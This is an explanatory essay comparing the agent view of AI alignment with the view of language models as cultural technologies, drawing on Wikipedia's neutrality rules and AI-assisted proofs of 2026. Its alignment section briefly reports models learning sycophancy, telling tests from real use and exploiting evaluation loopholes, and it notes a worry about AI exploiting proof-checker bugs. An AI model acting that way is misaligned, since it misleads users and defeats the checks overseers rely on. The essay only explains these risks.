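# What alignment should mean for language models viewed as cultural and reference technologies

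## Language models as a way of passing on culture, and what alignment means on that view

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which lets it write passages of its own. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on language models so that people can make requests in ordinary language. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as they should. In much of the work on alignment, researchers treat the system as an agent, or as something on its way to becoming one, and ask whether its goals match ours. A group of psychologists, statisticians and social scientists thinks this picture is wrong. They group language models with writing, print, the library catalogue and the encyclopedia, which give people access to what others have written. People ask whether a library catalogue is accurate,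 not whether it has good intentions. They also ask what it leaves out and who fixes it when it is wrong, and the institutions that run catalogues, encyclopedias and dictionaries have long worked on those questions.

### How an assistant is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of building an assistant. Developers first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. In the next stage, pre-training, they feed the text to a neural network, a large mesh of adjustable numbers called weights, and an algorithm changes the weights slightly whenever the network predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of answering questions.

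The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes pre-training as fitting a probability model. Given the tokens so far (words or pieces of words), the model assigns a probability p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) to each possible next token wₜ. Pre-training looks for the weights that maximize the sum of log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over the training text. That sum is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by matching the true frequencies. Pre-training therefore pushes the model towards the distribution of text that people really wrote, including their mistakes and prejudices. The user's prompt then narrows the distribution, and the answer is a sample from the kind of text that tends to follow such a prompt.

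Post-training changes this distribution on purpose. The developer may train the base model further on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or rank the model's answers, and training makes the better-rated kinds more likely. The textbook version of the method has a compact solution. Let p₀(y | x) be the probability, before this step, of answer y to request x, and let r(x, y) be a score that estimates how well the raters would like that answer. The ideal end point is

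p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where β controls how far the new model may stray from the old one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Shalizi calls this sort of thing "tilting" the distribution, and thinks its possibilities are huge. Nothing in r refers to truth, balance or sourcing unless the raters cared about them or the developer told them to. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, developers also use an automatic test in place of the raters.

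Two further layers do not change the model's weights. One is system instructions, text that the company places before the user's request, usually hidden from the user, to set the assistant's role and limits. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell explains these instructions, and much of post-training, as ways to keep a model in the character of a helpful assistant when its training text contains all sorts of characters. Such fixes can misfire, and Farrell's examples are an image generator that produced Black Nazi stormtroopers after its makers pushed it towards racial variety, and the chatbot Grok, which became "MechaHitler" after an effort to make it less woke.

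The other layer is retrieval. When a user asks a question, the product looks up documents on the web or in a private collection and gives them to the model along with the question. This lets a company update an assistant's facts without repeating pre-training.

### Alignment in its usual sense

Alignment usually means getting a system to pursue what its makers or users intend. A developer cannot write an intention directly into the weights, so the developer has to train on something measurable, such as the score r. The system may then learn whatever scores well, even if nobody intended it. If raters like being agreed with, agreement scores well, and the assistant learns sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A more capable system might behave well where its makers check and differently elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models now more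 often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. Developers also increasingly surround models with software that lets them plan, use tools and work towards a goal with little supervision. People who hold the agent view see these developments as the early stages of what they fear most, a capable system with its own aims that nobody can bring back under control.

On the agent view, the thing to align is inside the machine. Training shapes it, and good behaviour matters mainly as evidence about it.

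### From Gopnik's essay to the *Science* paper

Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how children learn, wrote about language models in the *Wall Street Journal* in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. She thought that people arguing over whether models such as GPT-3 were really smart or merely good at sounding smart were asking the wrong question. She wrote of these models that "Intelligence and agency are the wrong categories for understanding them" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

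A scholarly version, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's *Imitation versus Innovation*, followed in May 2023. It grouped the models with writing, print, libraries, internet search and language itself. It distinguished imitation, which passes on what somebody already knows, from innovation, which discovers something new through contact with the world, and called the models efficient imitation engines. Whether models only imitate is a separate dispute, and the ones tested in the paper are several generations old.

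Shalizi defines a cultural technology, in the strict sense, as one that changes how people learn from one another, as writing, printing and sound recording did. In a looser sense every technology is cultural, because people learn it from one another.

Gopnik later added Wikipedia to the list in an essay, "Stone Soup AI", which Willison (2025) quotes. The title comes from a folktale in which travellers offer to make soup out of stones, and the villagers end up contributing the carrots, onions and chicken. In a Los Angeles talk, which Alene Dawson reported for the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik contrasted this tale with the legend of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes control. She thinks the golem is the wrong story for current AI. In AI, the ingredients that give the soup its taste are the writing of millions of people and the labour of those who label data and rate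 answers.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, 2025), published in *Science* in March 2025, is the most developed short statement of the argument. Farrell and colleagues argue that language models combine two families of technology. Print, library catalogues and internet search bring people information that others have created. Markets, bureaucracies and elections go further and condense a mass of detail into something people can act on. A buyer who knows the price of a thing need not know how anyone produces it, and an official can govern by census categories without having met the population. Language models give access to what others have written, and they also rework it, turning ornate prose into plain language or a simple argument into flowery metaphor. Like prices and categories, they lose information in the process. Someone who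 asks an assistant for help with a job application is in effect dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated answers during post-training.

Farrell and colleagues call talk of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived." Humans and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and form new goals. A language model, they argue, estimates the probabilities of long sequences of words, and making it larger will not change what it is. They attribute hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements that assistants produce, to the lack of any conception of truth and falsity. In an earlier post on his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell likens a hallucination to static on an old telephone line, where noise has got into the message but the line has made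 no mistake. The *Science* paper attributes the nearly universal tendency to see these models as agents to the age-old habit of passing on information through invented characters: "Chatbots are the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit." People also talk about markets and states as if they wanted things.

Shalizi is blunter when he writes alone. He denies that models have beliefs, desires or intentions, or even goals in the sense that a thermostat has a goal. He says that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. He compares worrying that a model will grow into an uncontrollable intelligence to having nightmares about card catalogues going feral. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and Farrell call it a "category error" to expect large models to grow into agents with their own motives.

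The claim that language models are not agents is the less secure half of the argument. A base model is well described as a sampler of human text. But reinforcement learning then selects for results, and a model that has been repeatedly adjusted to pass tests may be more than a summary of what people wrote. Farrell and colleagues reasonably count human ratings as another human contribution, but they do not examine what the selection does. They also grant that an artificial system could in principle become an agent. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, report that the cultural-technology position is "increasingly accepted as orthodoxy" in AI. That is plausible for the mild claim that these systems draw on culture and shape it in turn. The claim that they are not agents is still in dispute, and Evans himself now writes about societies of AI agents.

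### What there is to align

Print needed institutions to make it tolerable. Farrell and colleagues recall that editors, peer review and libel law grew up around it, as deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission grew up around markets. These institutions worked unevenly, needed continual revision, and took sustained effort from people inside and outside those trades. The ones for print dealt with what was printed and with the people who ran the printing presses, not with any intentions of the machines.

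The failures described in the *Science* paper are of the same kind. Central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability built up until the crisis of 2008. Market prices can leave out the harm from carbon emissions, and the correction has to come from outside the market, for instance from a state that taxes emissions. Both failures happened because a summary left something out, not because of a hidden goal.

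If language models are technologies of this kind, alignment applies to an institution and its output, which include the company, the guidelines it gives its raters, and the answers it sends out. Post-training still matters as the point where the company applies an editorial standard, by deciding what earns a high reward r. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make a related criticism of training on human feedback, which they compare to a parent correcting a child. They propose "institutional alignment" through roles and norms. They note that a courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined positions, whoever fills them.

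| | Agent view | Cultural-technology view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object of judgement | The goals a system has learned, with its behaviour as evidence | The assistant's answers and the organisation behind them |
| Judges | Developers and safety testers | Editors, outside reviewers, readers and courts |
| Standard | What makers or users intend | Professional rules and the law |
| Failure | The system pursues something else, perhaps while appearing to comply | Answers are false, lopsided or unsourced, or errors stand and nobody answers for them |

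Suppose an assistant invents a court case to support a legal argument. Someone who sees the assistant as an agent will want to know why it happened, and whether training rewarded convincing answers over true ones. An editor can call the invention a fault without answering those questions, and will want to know who should have checked it, how the reader could have noticed, and who will correct it.

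The editorial approach does not depend on Shalizi being right about goals. Librarians and editors have goals of their own, and their institutions still judge their work by professional rules, so someone who believes that models have goals can want assistants to meet the same rules. But good answers do not prove that a system is harmless, because a system with bad aims could write a balanced article. If models do have goals, somebody has to check them, especially once models act as well as answer questions. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) calls for both aligned individual agents and well-designed institutions, and warns that institutions that improve collective performance do not necessarily direct it to good purposes.

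Supporters of the cultural-technology view also disagree about which problems to look for. Farrell sorts them into four camps. Gopnik's camp studies transmission, including what gets lost or distorted as information passes from one person to another. The second, which draws on the anthropologist Dan Sperber, studies reception. People expect a mind behind speech, and they may miss a model's wrong guesses because the guesses sound so plausible. In the third, the literary scholar Leif Weatherby treats language as a system that works independently of both the world and the speaker's intentions. In the fourth, Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe a model as a store of possible characters, none of them its true self. A company that checked only its assistant's facts would satisfy the first camp but miss much of what worries the second.

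None of this supplies a set of norms for assistants. The *Science* paper names editors, peer review and libel law but doesn't work out what an assistant's editor would do, or what rule should govern a disputed question. In her Los Angeles talk, Gopnik called for legal responsibility similar to libel and for regulation, remarking that even a hot-dog stand has to comply with plenty of it. Those are rules for companies, and they don't define a good answer. Kommers and colleagues come closer. They want evaluators to test repeatedly, include people and measure cultural context, and they would shift the emphasis from accuracy to meaning. That emphasis suits a poem or a letter, but it is little help when a reader needs the date of an election, which has only one right answer.

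### Three institutions that answer questions

Encyclopedias, dictionaries and library reference desks exist to answer strangers' questions, and the people who write or staff them have written a good deal about how to do it. Markets and bureaucracies offer little guidance on this.

An encyclopedia summarises what others have established about a subject, for readers new to it. In the older commercial model, used by the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a publisher employs editors, who commission articles from specialists. The editors answer to the publisher, which answers to buyers and reviewers. On Wikipedia, volunteers write the articles and most of the rules. They answer mainly to one another, since almost any reader can challenge or change a sentence. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts the site, leaves most content decisions to them.

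A dictionary records what words mean and how people use them. Its editors, lexicographers, gather examples from print and speech, sort them by sense and define each sense. The *Oxford English Dictionary* began with volunteers who copied quotations onto slips of paper and posted them in. Lexicographers are accountable to their publisher for the quality of their work, and they must base its content on the evidence. They have no power over how people use the words they record.

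Reference librarians help individual people with particular questions, at a desk, by telephone or online. They find out what the person needs, then find the answer or a source that contains it, usually in a work somebody else wrote. They are accountable to that person and to whoever runs the library, such as a city or a university. They are also accountable to their profession, for which the American Library Association adopted its first code of ethics in 1939.

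## How a model reuses human writing, and whether it only transmits

Encyclopedia articles, dictionary entries and librarians' answers all draw on what other people have written. A language model's answer is more loosely connected to its sources. Apart from passages it has memorised, the model holds no copies of the texts it learned from, and its answer is usually a new string of words. Shalizi still classes these models as "a new form of information retrieval" because of how they arrive at an answer.

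### From counts to answers

In the language of probability, a prompt is a condition on the distribution that pre-training has fitted. For a prompt x and an answer y made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ,

p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The fraction is the share of all text beginning with x that continues with y. The product is the same number calculated one token at a time. In practice, a model generates text this way, drawing a token, adding it to the text it conditions on, and then drawing the next.

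The simplest way to estimate such probabilities is to count. Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences about a large town's market day, of which 90 say Saturday and 10 say Sunday. It also has two sentences about a small village's market day, and both say Tuesday. Counting gives Saturday a probability of 90/100 for the town and Tuesday a probability of 2/2 for the village. For a hamlet that the corpus never mentions, counting gives 0/0, which is undefined. Counting fails in the same way for most prompts, because nobody has written exactly those words before.

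Smoothing gets round the problem by letting sentences about similar things count too, at a discount. If K(x, xᵢ) measures how similar the context of example i is to the prompt, the estimate for the next word w is

p̂(w | x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) · 1[wᵢ = w] / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where 1[wᵢ = w] equals 1 if example i continued with w, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a sentence about the same place counts in full and a sentence about another place counts one tenth.

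| Place | Sentences about it | Saturday | Sunday | Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town | 100 | 90% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Village | 2 | 75% | 8% | 17% |
| Hamlet | 0 | 88% | 10% | 2% |

The guess for the hamlet is now sensible, and the town's figures hardly change. The estimate for the village is poor, because it favours Saturday by more than four to one even though the only two sentences anyone wrote about the village give Tuesday.

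In a real model, training sets the discount. Statisticians call this kind of weighted average kernel smoothing, and Shalizi identifies it with attention, the part of a model that weighs earlier words when predicting the next one. Attention determines which contexts the model treats as alike, and so which differences it ignores. Shalizi doubts that neural networks are essential to this. He would like somebody to try Lempel–Ziv, the family of compression methods behind zip files, with comparable resources, though he accepts that it might do worse.

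### What the summary loses

The village's Tuesday is an example of lossiness. A summary small enough to use has to drop something, and what a model drops depends on how its developers score it. Training minimises an average error, Σₓ f(x) · L(x), where f(x) is how often a context occurs and L(x) is how badly the model predicts there. Reducing the error by 0.01 in a context that makes up a tenth of the corpus lowers the average by 0.001. Removing an error of 5 from a context that occurs once in a million lowers it by 0.000005. The small improvement therefore lowers the average 200 times as much, although a reader would notice only the large error. A bigger model can retain more rare details, but it still gives up accuracy in rare cases for accuracy in common ones.

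People who ask about a small language, a rare disease or a minor religious group may get an answer based on better-known, related ones. It may read as fluently as any other answer, often with no sign that the model had little information on the subject. A printed encyclopedia with no entry on the subject at least makes the gap visible. These readers are also the least able to catch a mistake, because they have so little else to read about it. Retrieval can help if the product finds the little that has been written and the model follows it. Researchers are also working on ways to measure a model's uncertainty.

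A summary can also favour some people over others. Chicago's nineteenth-century grain trade sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble fighting a scheme that looked purely technical. People can game language models in the same way, and some already plant text hoping to bias what models learn.

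### Where the developer edits

Developers of all major assistants use post-training to deliberately change the distribution of outputs, so a company can't defend a lopsided answer as a fair picture of what people write. Shalizi's favourite example of such a change is an image model that a hobbyist built to make pictures of an invented world, with an invented vocabulary. The hobbyist trained it almost entirely on the output of its own earlier versions. Hardly anything of the original corpus can be left in such a model, and the result mostly reflects the maker's taste. Chinese developers also use post-training for political editing, training models such as DeepSeek's to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

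Post-training can quite easily make an assistant more cautious, but it cannot put back a fact that nobody involved in the training knows. In the village example, suppose that before post-training "I don't know" has a probability of 1% as an answer to the question about the market, and that raters like this answer enough to multiply its weight by e⁵, or about 148, relative to the others. Its probability rises to 60%. But raters who have never heard of the village will score Saturday and Tuesday alike, so the odds between those two stay at 4.5 to 1 in favour of the wrong day.

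### Borrowed meaning

If a model's answer is a new string of words, it isn't obvious in what sense the original writers vouch for it. The most careful treatment of this question is Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), which calls the cultural-technology view "bibliotechnism" and examines it as a claim about meaning.

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. Lederman and Mahowald call this basic reference, and stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce it. The same word in a printed copy of the biography also refers to the poet, but derivatively, because a chain of causes connects the ink with what the biographer wrote. Nobody has to supervise that chain, so if a page comes loose and flies into a malfunctioning photocopier, the accidental copies still refer to Shakespeare.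 On the bibliotechnist view, everything a model writes has its meaning derivatively, if it has any.

Lederman and Mahowald test the idea on n-gram models, simple programs that choose each word based on the n − 1 words before it. With n at 1,000, such a program just copies passages, so it is in the same position as the photocopier. With n at 1, it draws single words from the corpus at random. Each word keeps its borrowed meaning, but the string as a whole has none, even on the rare occasion when it reads "Shakespeare was born in 1564". They compare that accident to sand dunes blown into the shape of a sentence. A program with n at 2 is closer to the borderline. It might produce "Shakespeare wrote plays", but only the verb connects the first word with the last.

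Modern models write intelligible sentences that nobody wrote before, which seems to be a problem for bibliotechnism. The defence starts with a crude program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful. The words get their meanings from earlier uses, and the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence. Lederman and Mahowald call this causal sensitivity, and offer a rough test for it: the output should have a given feature if and only if the source text has it.

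The feature to look for is intelligibility rather than grammar, since a sentence like "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

This defence works, but it establishes little, because a sentence can be intelligible and false. In print, a sentence that borrows its meaning usually has an author who meant it. The biographer asserted the sentence on page 131, and a reader who finds it wrong knows whom to blame. But nobody asserted that Obama was born in 1564. The corpus can explain why an assistant's new sentence means something, and researchers can sometimes trace which texts influenced it, but that doesn't give the reader a person who vouches for it.

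### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald then argue against the position they have defended. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under the new name. The model described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet on behalf of the third estate, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training text used it for him, so its reference can't come from an earlier use. In a second, harder case, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, invents names for its parts, and describes it with those names, so the things named are new as well as the names. They did not run this second test, but they expected models to pass it and worked out what would follow.

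A bibliotechnist could look elsewhere for the missing human intention. The people who rate answers might supply it, but models trained without raters can probably invent names too. The makers might supply it, as the maker of a thermometer does when the instrument shows a temperature nobody has ever thought about. But then, if one team built a model to score sentences and another built the same model as a chatbot, only the chatbot's text would mean anything, which seems odd. The user might supply it, but a random process could have generated the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising candidate, but they worry that a reader would understand the same words equally well if wind had formed them in sand.

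They prefer a simpler explanation, that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. They draw on interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. For example, a desire for coffee explains why somebody buys a cup far better than cell biology does, but a desire to fall explains nothing about an apple that gravity doesn't explain better. If the theory is right and intentions best explain how models use new names, then that use is evidence that models have intentions.

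How much evidence depends on how far one trusts the theory, which they do not claim to establish. Write I for interpretationism and A for the claim that models have such attitudes:

P(A) = P(A | I) · P(I) + P(A | not I) · P(not I)

If someone gives interpretationism a 20% chance, and the new names raise their P(A | I) from 30% to 60% and change nothing else, their P(A) rises by six percentage points. It would rise further if the behaviour were also evidence under rival theories of belief, and Lederman and Mahowald think it is under some of them. This is a reason to reconsider, but far from a refutation.

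A defender of bibliotechnism can also reply in the spirit of the paper's first half. In many passages of the corpus, somebody introduces a name and sticks to it, as with aliases, code names, characters in novels and variables in proofs. If a model can inherit intelligibility from its sources, it can plausibly inherit that practice too, and the words describing "Marion Starlight" borrow their reference in the ordinary way. Lederman and Mahowald would object that each such addition makes bibliotechnism more complicated and less predictive. The objection is fair, but it settles the matter only for someone who already thinks that the simplest useful explanation determines what a system believes. Their own conclusion is modest in any case, and they remark that rabbits and spiders have beliefs and desires too.

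### The mathematics of 2026

A sentence can borrow all its meaning from old texts and still state something nobody knew. Bibliotechnists make the stronger claim that cultural technologies are not themselves responsible for new ideas or information, and this claim became harder to defend in 2026.

The clearest case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In the accessible version given by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number of primes up to n differs by at most roughly √n from what it would be if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. His title makes fun of "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase that dismissed language models as mindless repeaters.

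In August 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased version of its Claude model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model did not find a proof, but it raised a lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic called this an unintended by-product of the request and concluded that models can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas. Gopnik could accept that description.

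In October, OpenAI announced three discoveries in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One was that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain computing problems are, is false. OpenAI described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's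 code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. These checks addressed a concern Aaronson had raised the day before, that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit bugs in Lean to prove something untrue.

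People learned that the Riemann hypothesis is true from text that a language model helped to write. So, at least in mathematics, models do more than pass on what somebody already knew. Defenders of the cultural-technology view can still say a good deal about where the new knowledge came from.

People who view language models as cultural technologies can say that the model recombined a tradition to produce its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Shalizi's (2026) talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions* describes generative AI as retrieval and synthesis that works by formula, adds that much of human culture works by formula too, and calls the result mechanised tradition. His earlier essay borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which dies with its owner, and intellect, the common stock of methods and conventions that anyone can learn to use. Alpöge's statement,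 quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, fits this account well. The proof descends from Stepanov's argument for an analogous problem about function fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta Magazine* that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. But human mathematicians also build on earlier methods, and nobody concludes that they merely transmit them. If recombination can prove the Riemann hypothesis, it can create knowledge.

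The critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasizes the human partner's role. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus thinks current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge says he chose the two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", with suggestions he expects to astonish specialists. He works for the company that makes Claude, which is a reason to discount his praise somewhat. Still, human guidance explains much less about OpenAI's October release. Torres relays *Quanta*'s report that it contained 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

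The best reply is that a model's proof is only text that resembles a proof until it is checked. Aaronson notes that mathematicians had not had to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one had failed. On this account, the model supplies candidates, and the knowledge comes from the model, checker and mathematicians together. This is a reasonable description, similar to what Farrell and colleagues say about markets. But accepting it means giving up the claim that nothing new comes out of the model, because a checker can only accept or reject a proof, and the model had to find this one first.

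Proof checkers still leave work for people, as a committee of physicists found when it examined another of OpenAI's results. This one concerned the quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but it is harder to establish that the theorem proved is the one announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, and also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Editors and referees look for the same faults in human submissions.

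Understanding of the proof is further behind. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge published no readable paper and estimates that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas. Encyclopedia editors can already report that the hypothesis is true, but they can't explain why until someone understands the proof.

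The literary scholar Ted Underwood, in *A more interesting upside of AI*, offers a version of the cultural-technology view that allows for all this. He argues that writing began as an echo of speech but later made possible the scientific paper, the novel and the index, which speech could not have supported. Models might similarly open up new forms of thought and still be cultural technologies. The mathematics of 2026 is consistent with this version, but not with the version on which models only imitate. Yiu and colleagues were right, though, that some discoveries need contact with the world. A computer can check a proof without such contact, but someone has to visit a village to find out which day it holds its market.

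### New knowledge without goals

A system can discover something without wanting anything. Shalizi retells a story from January 1956, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had designed the Logic Theorist, an early program for proving theorems, but were still waiting for their computer. Simon gathered his wife, their three children and some graduate students in a university building and gave each of them a card with one routine of the program or one part of its memory. Each person followed the instructions on their card when another routine called for them. Together they proved the theorems, though the youngest child was nine and nothing in the procedure required the children to understand the theorems or care about them.

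Having goals is different from being able to prove theorems. Rabbits, for example, want things but prove no theorems. A new theorem therefore does not show that the system that produced it has goals, and Shalizi could give up the claim that models only transmit while still denying that they are agents. An interpretationist might still argue that goals best explain how a model works on a long proof, where it sets itself intermediate steps and abandons dead ends. But that argument would rest on how the model behaved along the way, so it would be just as strong if the proof had failed.

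## Giving several perspectives their due weight

People ask assistants about gun control, the drinking age and the causes of wars, but no tool can settle these questions the way a proof checker can settle whether a theorem follows from its premises. Encyclopedia editors have the same problem, and Wikipedia's volunteers have written unusually detailed rules for dealing with it. Their neutral point of view rule requires an article to represent the significant views in reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) found a written version of the rule in 126 of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions.

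### How Wikipedia's editors work towards neutrality

An editor who follows the rule begins by looking for reliable sources. A source can be biased and still be reliable if it gets its facts right. A government press office, for example, gives only the official view, but it is an excellent source for the government's position. Wikipedia editors judge each source for its intended use instead of relying on a fixed list of approved sources. They apply stricter standards in medical articles and take disagreements to a public noticeboard. The English edition keeps a summary of past decisions about sources that come up often, but editors can still argue for an exception.

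Next the editor works out which views appear in those sources and how prominent each one is. Due weight means covering each view in proportion to that prominence. It also depends on the article's subject. The belief that the Earth is flat deserves no prominence in the article on the Earth, but its history is long enough for an article of its own.

Editors also attribute opinions to the people who hold them and state uncontested facts directly. An article should not state that genocide is evil, though it may report that a named person has called it the epitome of human evil. It should not say "Scientists believe that the Earth is round" either, because that presents a fact as an opinion.

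A text can satisfy all of this and still be harsh. If the reliable sources on a politician are overwhelmingly critical, a neutral article will be critical too. Johnson and colleagues write that the summary has to be impartial, though its content may not look impartial. Editors describe a dispute without resolving it or looking for a middle ground between the parties. Individual edits don't have to be neutral, because the rule applies to their combined result. People with opposite opinions each add what the others left out.

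### False balance

False balance means presenting views as closer in standing than they are. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, quote an example from Wikipedia's policy, a sentence that gives Simon Wiesenthal's description of the Holocaust as a program to exterminate the Jewish people in Germany and then adds that David Irving disputes this. Practically every historian accepts Wiesenthal's description, and Irving speaks for a tiny minority, but the sentence presents the matter as a disagreement between two men. Shortening Irving's part would not help, because the mistake is attributing an established fact to one activist.

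Assistants may be especially prone to giving each side a paragraph regardless of merit. Doing so offends few people, so raters may well reward it. An assistant that has learned from what people most often write can also make the opposite mistake and leave out a serious minority view, or it can repeat a popular belief that no reliable source supports.

### One lake, three answers

Suppose the fish in a lake have died out, and people offer three explanations: fertiliser from farms, warmer water, and secret dumping by a factory. An editor finds 20 reliable sources, of which 15 favour fertiliser, four warmer water and one dumping. In a poll of local residents, 30% blame fertiliser, 15% warmer water and 55% the factory. A broadcaster might ignore both counts and give each explanation equal time. An answer of 300 words would then divide in one of these ways:

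| Explanation | By reliable sources | By public opinion | By equal time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fertiliser | 225 words | 90 words | 100 words |
| Warmer water | 60 words | 45 words | 100 words |
| Dumping | 15 words | 165 words | 100 words |

The same formula produces every column. The share of the answer that goes to view v is

w(v) = Σₛ r(s) · a(s, v) / Σₛ r(s)

where s runs over everyone who gets a say, r(s) is how much their say counts, and a(s, v) is 1 if they favour v and 0 otherwise. The denominator adds up all the say there is. Dumping gets 1/20 if only the reliable sources count, 55/100 if every resident counts once, and 1/3 if each explanation sends one spokesperson. The value judgement lies in the choice of denominator, and somebody has made that choice before the writing starts.

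Giving each view equal time still requires a judgement about how many views there are. If the people who accuse the factory of dumping split into those who suspect solvents and those who suspect heavy metals, three views become four, and dumping gets half the answer instead of a third.

Agreeing on which sources are reliable doesn't settle the argument either. Suppose the editor also accepts ten articles from the local newspaper, eight blaming the factory and two blaming fertiliser. Dumping's share of the sources then rises from 5% to 30%, or nine out of 30. Wikipedia editors would argue about whether the newspaper did its own reporting and whether eight articles based on one tip should count as eight. They don't really apply a formula, but they have to answer the same questions to judge prominence.

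If a company makes none of these choices, its model still weights perspectives by their share of the training text, so a resident who posted about the factory a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as one who posted once.

Whose views should count most depends on the question. A poll of residents is poor evidence of what killed a town's fish. But if the question is whether the town should restrict farming to bring the fish back, scientists can estimate the costs and effects, but they have no special authority on how much the fish are worth to the town, so the residents' views matter a great deal. Most political questions involve both facts and values, and a good answer may need to weight perspectives differently for each.

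### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can reflect more than one view. With Overton pluralism, a single answer covers the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions the public takes seriously at a given time. With steerable pluralism, the model adopts whichever perspective the user asks for. With distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as people in some population would give it.

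An Overton-pluralistic assistant would go through the reasonable explanations for the dead fish in the lake in one reply. A steerable one would write a speech in the voice of a resident who suspects the factory if a user asked for it. A distributional one that matched the residents' views would blame the factory in 55 conversations out of 100, and each reader would see only one explanation. This would help a pollster simulate the town, but it wouldn't help someone trying to find out why the fish died.

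Some early research on political bias tested for the distributional kind. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a tool that compares the leanings of models with public opinion polls. Shibani Santurkar, its first author, said that certain models often expressed the dominant view of some groups and underrepresented others. This is a fault in a model meant to simulate the public, but an encyclopedia doesn't need to match the polls on what killed the fish.

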